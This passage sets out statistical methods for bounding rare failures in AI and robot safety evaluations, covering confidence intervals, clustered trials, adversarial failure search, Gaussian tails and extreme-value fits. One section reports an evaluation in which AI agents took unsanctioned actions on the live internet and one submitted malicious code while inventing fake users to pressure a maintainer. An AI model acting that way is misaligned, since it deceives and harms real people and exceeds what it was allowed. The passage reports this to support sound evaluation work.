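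*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, also uses Wilson intervals, on the grounds that they are tighter than Clopper-Pearson intervals. With zero failures, however, the Wilson interval is slightly wider, with an upper limit of 3.8/n compared with 3.7/n for Clopper-Pearson. For a claim about rare failures, the guaranteed coverage of Clopper-Pearson probably matters more than a narrower interval.

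### Ten thousand draws from the same prompt

Angell and colleagues repeatedly sampled replies to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, a good example of what direct sampling can reveal and how much computation it takes. The benchmark's judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the results for all five models.

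| Model | Requests answered harmfully under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply. This share would keep rising with more tries, so it should not be read as the probability of a harmful reply. The two columns differ in both the decoding rule and the number of tries, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from random sampling and how much from trying 10,000 times.

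Small samples can also give the wrong ranking of the models. With few draws per request, the 8B Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen, but after 1,000 draws it had answered more.

On about 81 of the 313 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful reply in 10,000 draws. The rule of three bounds the elicitation probability of any one of these requests at 3 in 10,000, but the evaluator selected them after seeing the results. If all 313 requests had an elicitation probability of exactly 3 in 10,000, about 16 would still show no harmful replies by chance. The evaluator can divide the 5% error among the 313 requests to get a bound that holds for all the requests with no harmful replies at once with 95% confidence. This raises the bound to 8.7 in 10,000.

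Even this modest result took 3.13 million replies per model. Bounding each request's failure probability at one in a million would take about 940 million, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer replies. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results.

### What counts as one trial

Ten thousand independent replies to one prompt provide very little information about a different prompt. An evaluator who pools replies across prompts therefore has less information than one would expect from the total number of replies.

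Kaur illustrates this with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause harm. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so the 1,640 responses were not independent trials. The rate per response, which is what matters to users, cannot be calculated from the card. Kaur makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the previous replies, they count as one trial.

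The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If an evaluator writes 2,995 prompts by varying templates, with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 3.4 times as large, and the prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. The correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations support this advice. When questions were clustered, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Gaussian intervals corrected for clustering still failed on small samples.

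A July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much the choice of trial can matter. AISI ran its challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the worst episode, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented other users to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

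Of the 19 actions, 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals below are 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from these counts.

| What the evaluator counts | Count | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Actions, as if each came from its own run | 19 of 122 | 15.6% | 9.6% to 23.2% |
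| Mythos 5 runs | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

Treating the actions as independent nearly doubles the estimate, and the resulting interval excludes the observed share of runs with an unsanctioned action. It also makes the estimate look more precise, because the relative error is about 23% for 19 independent failures, compared with 32% for 10. But an agent that has decided to deceive a maintainer will take several steps to do so, and the later steps add little information about how often agents decide to deceive.

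The 8.2% figure does not describe any of the models well either, since it averages a model that misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs with several that never did. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and some runs shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its intended scope. The per-run intervals are therefore probably too narrow as well, though it is hard to say by how much.

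All 122 runs also used one challenge under unusual settings, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Likewise, tests that find no failures bound the failure rate only in the situations they sample. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release auditing. It has since added to its tests a misconfigured task with no legitimate solution.

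### When rare failures carry most of the loss

Random testing works least well when failures are both rare and extremely harmful. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a company whose self-driving car does more harm in one crash than good in 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, so the company would have to test it for at least that distance. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is that low.

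A shorter test can give a badly misleading average. Suppose each safe mile is worth 1, a crash is worth −100 million, and the car crashes once in 10 million miles. On average, the car loses about 9 per mile. But a 100,000-mile test has a 99% chance of including no crash, and would then show a gain of 1 per mile.

Uesato and colleagues also make the argument with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. The required number of samples grows with the square of the range of possible losses, so a crash with 100 million times the loss of ordinary driving would require 10^16 times as many trips. This is a worst case, because the inequality uses only the range of losses, not the probability of a crash. At a crash probability of 10^−8, the variance of the loss is about 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, so the factor is closer to 100 million, which still means far too many trips for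 most companies.

Their alternative is to search for failures. They tested it on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid with 21 joints, which failed if it fell over. The tracks and starting poses were random. (The car took its most likely action at test time, which roughly halved its failure rate, so its failures did not come from sampling actions.)

The search uses a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the network on data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The search draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails.

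| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, by adversarial search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the network | 750 | 15,000 |

(The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates are within a factor of 3 with 95% probability.)

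At one failure in 110,000 episodes, an evaluator would need to run about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fail. Training took fewer than 300,000, so an evaluator could test the agent for as long as its developers had trained it and still see no failures. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, and after 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36.

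The search relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the search would not be enough if the final agent failed in entirely new ways. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, had a related problem with one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed under others.

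Finding a failure is a different task from estimating how often failures happen. The search made the humanoid fall about once in 33 episodes because it used difficult poses, but the humanoid's failure rate was about 1 in 110,000. A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail and gives its developers something to fix, but the number of attempts it took does not measure risk. An evaluator also cannot apply the rule of three to a search that finds nothing, since the rule applies only when the test conditions come from the distribution of interest.

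To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues reweighted each result to correct for how they had selected the starting conditions. They showed that the fastest way to find one failure is to test the most dangerous starting condition repeatedly, but this gives no information about other starting conditions. Sampling for an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, which is why estimating the humanoid's failure rate took 15,000 episodes, while finding one failure took 33.

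## What a Gaussian assumption does to the estimate

When failures are too rare to count, their probability can be estimated by fitting a Gaussian, because a mean and a standard deviation determine the whole curve. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the Gaussian assumption is correct, the number of samples needed to estimate a probability p grows only like the square of log(1/p). For an event six standard deviations above the mean, about 72,000 samples give a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 billion for direct counting. The 10% doesn't include the error that arises if the quantity isn't Gaussian, which is usually larger.

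The assumption enters safety evaluations in several ways, often without anyone stating it. An engineer sets a limit at the mean plus k standard deviations and reads the failure rate from a Gaussian table. An evaluator reports the mean and variance of a cost as if they fixed its tail. Some safe reinforcement-learning methods model episode cost as Gaussian, and *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes one, concedes that the approximation can miss heavy tails and distributions with several peaks. Forecasters of language-model risk sometimes fit a Gaussian to a transformed score, such as a logarithm. (If the score is the logarithm of a cost, this makes the cost itself lognormal, and so heavy-tailed.)

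In the earlier example from Tetteh and Fleming, one episode in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the mean cost is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation overestimates how often an episode exceeds the budget of 25, giving 31% when the true rate is 10%. It also underestimates how often the cost reaches 100, giving 0.13% when the true rate is again 10%.

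### Four distributions with the same mean and variance

The table compares four distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each entry is the one-sided probability of exceeding the stated level.

| Distribution | Above 2 | Above 4 | Above 6 | Expected number above 6 in a million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.3% | 0.003% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| Laplace | 3.0% | 0.17% | 1 in 9,700 | 100 |
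| Student-t, ν = 3 | 2.0% | 0.31% | 1 in 1,050 | 950 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Gaussian entries come from standard tables. The others have simple formulas once each distribution has the right scale. A Laplace with scale b has variance 2b², so b must be 1/√2, and

P(X > k) = ½ e^(−√2 k).

A Student-t with three degrees of freedom has variance 3, so dividing it by √3 gives variance 1. Its exceedance probability is then

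P(X > k) = (1/π) [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)],

which is close to 0.21/k³ for large k. A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so a is √3, or about 1.73, and nothing lies beyond that.

At two standard deviations, the Student-t has the lowest exceedance probability of the three unbounded distributions. Rare, very large values contribute much of its variance, so its other values must lie closer to the mean to keep the variance at 1. A limit set two standard deviations above the mean would be exceeded about as often as a Gaussian table predicts, and slightly less often for the Student-t. At six standard deviations, the table underestimates the Student-t's exceedance probability by a factor of almost a million.

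Ahn and colleagues give a similar example with a fitted tail. For data with mean 10 and variance 2, the probability of exceeding 16.3 is about 4.2 in a million under a Gaussian. It is about 1,000 times higher under a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same data, and we can't tell from the mean and variance which estimate is right.

### Why ordinary checks miss the difference

In a sample of 1,000 actions, the expected number above two standard deviations is 23 for the Gaussian, 30 for the Laplace and 20 for the Student-t. These counts vary by about five from sample to sample, so they hardly distinguish the three distributions. Above four standard deviations, the expected numbers are 0.03, 1.7 and 3.1. A single value above four standard deviations is therefore strong evidence against the Gaussian, but it doesn't show whether the Laplace or the Student-t fits better. Even three or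 more such values, which is about what the Student-t predicts, would appear in about a quarter of Laplace samples.

Many evaluators rely on a general goodness-of-fit test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of the sample below each level with the share expected under the proposed distribution, and takes the largest gap. *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2012) explains that the test rejects the distribution at the usual 5% level if this gap exceeds about 1.358/√n, which is 0.043 for 1,000 samples. At four standard deviations, the Gaussian and the Student-t differ by only 0.003, a gap that would reach the threshold only with about 200,000 samples.

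With 1,000 samples, the test would usually reject a Gaussian for data from the Laplace or the Student-t. It would do so because of their centres, where both have sharper peaks than a Gaussian, which produces gaps of 0.06 to 0.09 well within one standard deviation of the mean. A policy with a Gaussian centre and a dangerous tail would not produce these gaps. If a policy is exactly Gaussian except that one action in 1,000 is a command at six standard deviations, the gap is at most 0.001 at any level, and the test would need about 1.8 million samples to detect it reliably. Checking only the largest of 5,000 actions would reveal the fault 99% of the time.

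The test is weak in the tail because it applies the same threshold to every gap. If the true share of draws below a level is u, the observed share has variance u(1 − u)/n, which is largest in the middle and shrinks to zero at both ends. A gap of 0.005 is therefore ordinary noise near the median but very unlikely to be noise in the far tail. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud divide each gap by its own standard deviation, which gives all levels equal weight. For example, a Gaussian exceeds 3.1 standard deviations about once in 1,000 draws, while the Student-t exceeds the same level 6.4 times in 1,000. This gap of 0.0054 is an eighth of the ordinary threshold, but it is 5.4 of its own standard deviations, which is above the weighted test's threshold of 3.44 at this sample size.

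Fitting the Gaussian to the same data makes the ordinary test even weaker. *Enhanced models for stellar Doppler noise* (2014) warns that the test is valid only if the evaluator fixes the proposed distribution in advance. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from the sample brings the curve closer to the data, so too many bad fits pass the standard threshold.

A quantile plot is more useful for checking a Gaussian assumption than a single test result. It plots the sorted observations against the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size, so Gaussian data lie near a straight line. In a sample of 1,000, the largest value should be a little above 3 for a Gaussian, but typically above 4 for a Laplace and around 6 for the Student-t. The last points for the Laplace and Student-t therefore rise visibly above the line.

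A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the share of observations above each level. It helps to separate the alternatives to the Gaussian, because the shape of the curve depends on how quickly the tail falls:

| Distribution | Fall in probability from 2 to 4 | Fall in probability from 4 to 6 | Shape on a log-survival plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 720-fold | 32,000-fold | bends down ever more steeply |
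| Laplace | 17-fold | 17-fold | straight line |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 6.6-fold | 3.2-fold | flattens out |

Neither plot contains information beyond the largest observation, and the last few points are always noisy. With 1,000 samples, an evaluator can often rule out the Gaussian but will find it hard to tell a straight line from one that is starting to flatten.

### What the mean and variance can guarantee

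Without a tail model, the mean and variance still provide an upper bound. Let X have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let λ be a positive distance above the mean. For any positive u, X can be at least μ + λ only if (X − μ + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The average of (X − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so

P(X ≥ μ + λ) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²). This is Chebyshev's one-sided bound, or Cantelli's inequality. At k standard deviations the bound is 1/(1 + k²), so at six standard deviations it is 1/37, or about 2.7%.

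The bound is 28 times the true probability for the Student-t, 260 times for the Laplace and 27 million times for the Gaussian. But *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter and still hold for every distribution. Some distributions reach the bound exactly, as in Tetteh and Fleming's example, where a cost of 100 is three standard deviations above the mean and the bound and the true probability are both 1/10.

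*(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) compares the safety margins required under a Gaussian assumption and under the general bound. For an exceedance probability of 1 in 1,000, the margin is 3.1 standard deviations under the Gaussian assumption and 31.6 under the general bound. For 1 in a million, the margins are 4.75 and 1,000. Few useful policies could leave a margin of 1,000 standard deviations, so in practice the bound can support claims about moderately rare events but not very rare ones.

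An evaluator who knows more about the distribution can get a tighter bound. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) recommends using the tightest inequality whose conditions hold. If the distribution has a single peak, the Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality multiplies the bound by 4/9 at these distances, which gives about 1 in 83 at six standard deviations. This reduction is small compared with the factor of 27 million for a true Gaussian.

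These guarantees also require the true mean and variance, and a sample can miss the events that produce most of the variance. In the earlier example of an accident that causes a loss of 1,000 once in a million episodes, the true standard deviation is 1, but 1,000 test episodes would almost certainly all have zero loss. The estimated standard deviation would be 0, and the bound calculated from it would rule out accidents.

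### Where the Gaussian is right, or too pessimistic

In a given state, a Gaussian policy's unclipped actions are exactly Gaussian, because the policy samples them from a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the network outputs. The assumption fails when the evaluator pools actions from states with different standard deviations. In the earlier example, fitting one Gaussian to the pooled actions gave an estimate 32,000 times too low.

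For bounded quantities, a fitted Gaussian can overstate the risk because it gives some probability to impossible values, such as torques above the motor's maximum or costs above the most an episode can incur. *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) likewise treats the positions of a robot and an obstacle as Gaussian, although both are in a bounded environment.

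The overstatement can be large well before the limit. Suppose a robot's final position error is the sum of twelve independent errors, each uniform between −½ and ½ centimetre. The sum cannot exceed 6 cm, and its standard deviation is 1 cm because each error has variance 1/12. The probability that it exceeds 2 cm is 2.2%, close to the Gaussian's 2.3%. The Gaussian probability is 3.7 times too high at 4 cm and about 140 times too high at 5 cm. An engineer who relied on the Gaussian at these thresholds would err on the side of safety but might reject a robot that meets the requirement.

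### The central limit theorem and the tails of sums

A Gaussian can badly underestimate the probability of a rare event even when the cost of a rollout is a sum over many steps, which is the reason evaluators often give for using one. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms from one distribution with finite variance is approximately Gaussian, meaning that the difference between the true and Gaussian probabilities is small. When both probabilities are tiny, their difference is small even if one is many times the other. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the Gaussian gives 1 in a billion, the difference is only about 0.0001, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 100,000.

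The Gaussian approximation holds further into the tail for some distributions of the terms than for others. The table gives the probability of exceeding the mean by six standard deviations, for one term and for the sum of 100 independent terms. The probabilities for sums of non-Gaussian terms are approximate.

| Distribution of each term | One term | Sum of 100 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1 in 2 billion |
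| Gaussian | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Laplace | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 290 million |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 10,000 |

Summing 100 Laplace terms reduces the Gaussian estimate's error from a factor of 100,000 to about 3.5. The Gaussian assumption works best for sums like this one, with many independent, light-tailed terms that each contribute little to the total. Summing 100 Student-t terms barely reduces the error, because a single term can be large enough to exceed the threshold by itself.

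*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) gives the same contrast for just two variables with a very large sum: one accounts for nearly all of it if they are heavy-tailed, and each contributes about half if they are light-tailed. (The second statement holds for the Gaussian but not for every light tail. With two exponential variables, all ways of dividing the sum are equally likely.)

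For power-law tails, a result by the mathematician Nagaev combines the two routes to a large sum. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, restate and extend it. If the n terms are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a moment slightly higher than the second is finite, then for large n

P(sum > x) ≈ P(Z > x/(σ√n)) + n P(X > x),

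where Z is a standard Gaussian and X is one term. The first part is the probability that many terms are each slightly high. The second is the probability that one of the n terms exceeds x on its own.

For Student-t terms with standard deviation 1, a level k standard deviations above the mean of the sum is x = k√n. The second part is then about 0.21/(k³√n), so at a fixed k it falls only as fast as 1/√n. At six standard deviations with 100 terms, it is about 1 in 10,000, as in the table. The sum would need about a trillion terms for this to fall to the Gaussian value of one in a billion. The Gaussian part is larger than the second part only up to about 3.2 standard deviations for 100 terms, and about 4.6 for a million terms.

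A Gaussian can underestimate tail probabilities even when the distribution has no power-law tail. Burov (2026), in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, studied sums of 50 terms whose density falls like e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed but has finite moments of every order. The Gaussian matched the centre of the sum's exact distribution but fell much too fast in the tail. The single-jump formula, which attributes a large sum to one large term, was also inaccurate over much of the range because it ignores the variation in the other 49 terms. Burov got a good approximation throughout by keeping the exact distribution for one term, using a Gaussian for the other 49, and subtracting the part counted more than once.

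Data on individual terms can miss the jumps as well. Huang and colleagues removed the tail that each term reaches once in 1,000 draws, then recalculated a probability for the sum whose true value was about 1 in 100,000. With Student-t terms of 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom, the result was close to zero relative to the true value. In a separate test with 100,000 observations, the estimates for sums of lognormal terms were even worse than those for a Student-t with five degrees of freedom, although the lognormal's tail is eventually lighter.

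All of these results assume independent terms, and a rollout can break that assumption even when each step's cost is bounded. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and each step has a cost of 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. In one episode out of 100, a sensor fault raises that probability to 50% for the whole episode. The total cost then has a mean of 14.9 and a standard deviation of 49 across episodes. A total above 400 is 7.9 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability under a Gaussian is about 2 in 10^15. The true probability is 1%, because almost every episode with the fault exceeds 400. Chebyshev's one-sided bound is much closer, at 1.6%.

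## Fitting an extreme-value model to the largest observations

A Gaussian fit uses all the data, so the many ordinary values largely determine what it predicts about the rare ones. Extreme-value theory models only the largest observations. It relies on two limit theorems, which show that the tails of most common distributions take one of a few forms far enough out, whatever their shape in the middle.

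### Two limit theorems

The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem describes maxima. Let M be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that for each n there are constants a > 0 and b for which the distribution of (M − b)/a approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit does not put all its probability on one point. Then, apart from a change of location and scale, the limit must be

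P((M − b)/a ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0.

The number ξ is the shape parameter. The limit is a Fréchet distribution if ξ is positive and a reverse Weibull if ξ is negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution.

The exponential distribution with mean 1 is an easy example. One draw exceeds x + ln n with probability e^(−x)/n, so all n draws stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches the Gumbel formula as n grows.

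The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem describes exceedances over a threshold u. It applies to exactly the same distributions, with the same ξ. As u rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the amount by which X exceeds u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) with some scale σ:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

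| Shape | Tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | power law, falling like x^(−1/ξ) | Student-t (ξ = 1/ν), Cauchy (ξ = 1) |
| ξ = 0 | falls faster than every power law | Gaussian, Laplace, lognormal |
| ξ < 0 | ends at u − σ/ξ | uniform (ξ = −1), Beta policy (ξ = −1/β) |

*Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses the limit in the last row, u − σ/ξ, to examine whether human lifespans have a maximum.

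The lognormal is heavy-tailed but has ξ = 0, so finding that ξ is zero rules out a power law but not a heavy tail. In practice, fits to lognormal data rarely give ξ near 0. If the lognormal's logarithm has standard deviation 1, the closest-matching GPD just above the 99% quantile has ξ of about 0.25, and ξ is still about 0.16 at a threshold that only one draw in a million exceeds. Huang and colleagues estimated ξ from samples of a lognormal and of a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution, which also has ξ = 0, and got values mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. They consider these positive estimates a useful warning, because such distributions cause the same underestimation as power laws.

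Neither theorem specifies how high the threshold must be. Like the central limit theorem, both allow a large relative error far into the tail.

### From a threshold to a probability

Suppose an evaluator has n independent costs, one from each rollout, and wants the probability that a cost exceeds a high level x. They first choose the threshold u. If u is low, the exceedances include values that are not extreme enough for the GPD to describe well, which biases the fit. Raising u reduces this bias but leaves fewer exceedances, so the fit is noisier.

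Let y₁, …, yₖ be the amounts by which k of the costs exceed u. Maximum likelihood chooses the ξ and σ that make these amounts most probable, by maximising

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

The usual standard errors for this fit require ξ to be above −½.

A mean-excess plot helps with the choice of threshold. For each level v, it shows the average amount by which the costs above v exceed v. If a GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, this average is

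(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. The line rises if ξ is positive, stays flat if ξ is zero and falls if ξ is negative. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight, and acknowledges that this takes subjective judgement.

Choosing the threshold automatically is risky. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) applied an automatic procedure to rainfall data from Padova. The procedure chose the lowest candidate threshold, 13.6 mm, although the fitted line was below every point above 40 mm.

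The evaluator can also refit the GPD at a series of higher thresholds. If the GPD holds above u, then at a higher threshold v the shape should still be ξ and the scale should be σ + ξ(v − u). A parameter-stability plot shows whether the estimates follow this pattern. A quantile plot of the exceedances against the fitted GPD is the best of these plots for spotting a few very large costs that the GPD fits poorly.

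The estimated tail probability multiplies the share of costs above the threshold by the fitted GPD:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The uncertainty in this estimate is very lopsided, so a symmetric 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly, and profile likelihood does better. For each candidate probability p, the evaluator finds the best-fitting GPD that implies p, and keeps p in the 95% interval if that GPD's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. *A modeler's guide* notes that profile-likelihood intervals for the GPD's parameters tend to have better coverage than symmetric ones, especially at high thresholds. The alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole fit on each resample and takes the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities.

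### An example with 10,000 costs

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 costs exceed 5, that the fitted scale is 1, and that a cost above 20 is unsafe. No cost in the sample is anywhere near 20. The answer depends almost entirely on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Probability of a cost above 20 | Expected number in a million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 in 100,000 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0 | 3 in a billion | 0.003 |
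| −0.1 | 0 (the upper limit is 15) | 0 |

For ξ = 0.2, for example, the calculation is 0.01 × (1 + 0.2 × 15)^(−5) = 0.01 × 4^(−5), which is about 0.00001.

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.12 for 100 exceedances and an estimate of 0.2. A 95% interval for ξ therefore runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, and even −0.1 is only 2.5 standard errors from the estimate. A lower ξ fits best with a larger scale, which partly offsets its effect on the tail, but the probability of a cost above 20 still ranges from less than 1 in a billion to about 6 in 100,000. Reporting only "1 in 100,000" would hide most of this uncertainty.

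Raising the threshold to check the fit quickly leaves few observations. If ξ is 0.2, only about 19 of the 100 costs above 5 also exceed 7, and the standard error of ξ at a threshold of 7 is 0.28.

More rollouts improve both the GPD estimate and direct counting. With a million rollouts and 10,000 exceedances, the standard error of ξ would be 0.012 and the relative error of the estimated probability about 16%. Counting the ten or so costs above 20 in the same data would give a relative error of about 32%. The GPD estimate is still more accurate, provided the model is correct, but counting doesn't depend on a model.

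### The Hill estimator

An evaluator who already assumes a power law can estimate ξ more simply. The Hill estimator compares each of the k largest values with the next one down, the (k + 1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(Xⱼ/Xₖ₊₁), for the k largest values Xⱼ.

This works because, under an exact power law, log(X/u) is exponentially distributed with mean ξ for values of X above u. The standard error is ξ/√k, much smaller than for the GPD. As with the threshold, the evaluator has to choose k. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) describes the usual rule, which is to plot the estimate against k and take the largest k at which the estimate is stable.

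The Hill estimator is badly misleading when the tail isn't an exact power law. The ratios are all above 1, so their logarithms are positive and the estimate is too. In the example above, the estimate would average 0.16 if the true ξ were −0.1, 0.17 if it were 0, 0.20 if it were 0.2 and 0.24 if it were 0.4, with a standard error of only about 0.02. The evaluator would get an apparently precise estimate of roughly 0.2 in all four cases. The resulting probability of a cost above 20 would be about 1,000 times too high if the true ξ were 0, and about 2.6 times too low if it were 0.4.

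The estimate also depends on where zero is set on the cost scale. If ξ is 0.2, adding 10 to every cost lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0.08, although the shape of the tail is the same. The same shift does not change the shape parameter of a fitted GPD.

Huang and colleagues prefer estimators that can return negative values. They tested two, and the better one, the moment estimator, gave mostly positive values for power-law samples of 10,000 but could not reliably rank the samples by how heavy their tails were.

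### Where the fit goes wrong

If the threshold is too low, collecting more data can make the interval worse. Huang and colleagues fitted a GPD to data from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and used it to estimate a probability of about 6 in 100 million for a sum of such terms. They bootstrapped the fit to get 95% intervals and repeated the experiment 30 times at each sample size. With the threshold set so that 5% of the data exceeded it, the maximum-likelihood intervals contained the true probability 27% of the time with 100,000 observations, and never with a million. The extra data had narrowed the interval around a biased estimate. With the threshold at the top 0.5%, the intervals from a million observations contained the truth 97% of the time. (Some applications use far lower thresholds than either. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization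 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set theirs at the mean cost when they use a GPD in policy training.)

Gaussian data approach the limit extremely slowly. Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, showed that even with the best choice of constants, the gap between the distribution of the largest of n Gaussian draws and the Gumbel shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, proved that the gap can be kept below 1/ln n, improving on Hall's bound of 3/ln n. Their bound is 0.14 for 1,000 draws and 0.07 for a million, so halving it requires squaring the number of draws. *Convergence rate of extremes for the general error distribution* notes that the gap for exponential data shrinks like 1/n.

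This slow convergence can cause large errors in either direction. Suppose an evaluator knows that ξ = 0 for a Gaussian and so attaches an exponential tail at the 99% quantile, with the scale that matches the Gaussian there. The estimated probability of exceeding six standard deviations is then about 6 in 10 million, nearly 600 times too high. If the evaluator estimates ξ from the data instead, the value that best matches the Gaussian tail just above that threshold is about −0.13. The GPD with that ξ ends at 5.3 standard deviations, so it gives zero probability of exceeding six, which actually happens about once in a billion draws.

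Both of these errors shrink as the threshold rises. With a mixture, a higher threshold may not help, because the sample may contain nothing from the dangerous component. Suppose the costs in ordinary rollouts have an exponential tail, as in the ξ = 0 row of the table, but one rollout in 100,000 has a sensor fault and costs 50. A sample of 10,000 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no fault. The plots would then show no problem, and the fitted GPD would put the probability of a cost above 20 at 3 in a billion, when the true probability is more than 3,000 times higher. The theorem still holds for this distribution in the limit, but the approximation becomes accurate only at thresholds far above anything in the data.

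Dependence reduces the information in the exceedances. Hsing, Hüsler and Reiss (1996), in *The Extremes of a Triangular Array of Normal Random Variables*, showed that extremes cluster when neighbouring values in a Gaussian sequence are very strongly correlated. A controller whose noise changes slowly from step to step could produce such clusters. If 100 exceedances come in 20 bursts of five, they carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error of ξ rises from 0.12 to about 0.27. The usual remedy is to keep only the largest value in each burst, or to analyse one total per rollout.

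If a deployment produces one exceedance on average, the chance of at least one is 63% when exceedances are independent, but about 18% when they come in bursts of five. Any incident will then involve several unsafe actions in a row.

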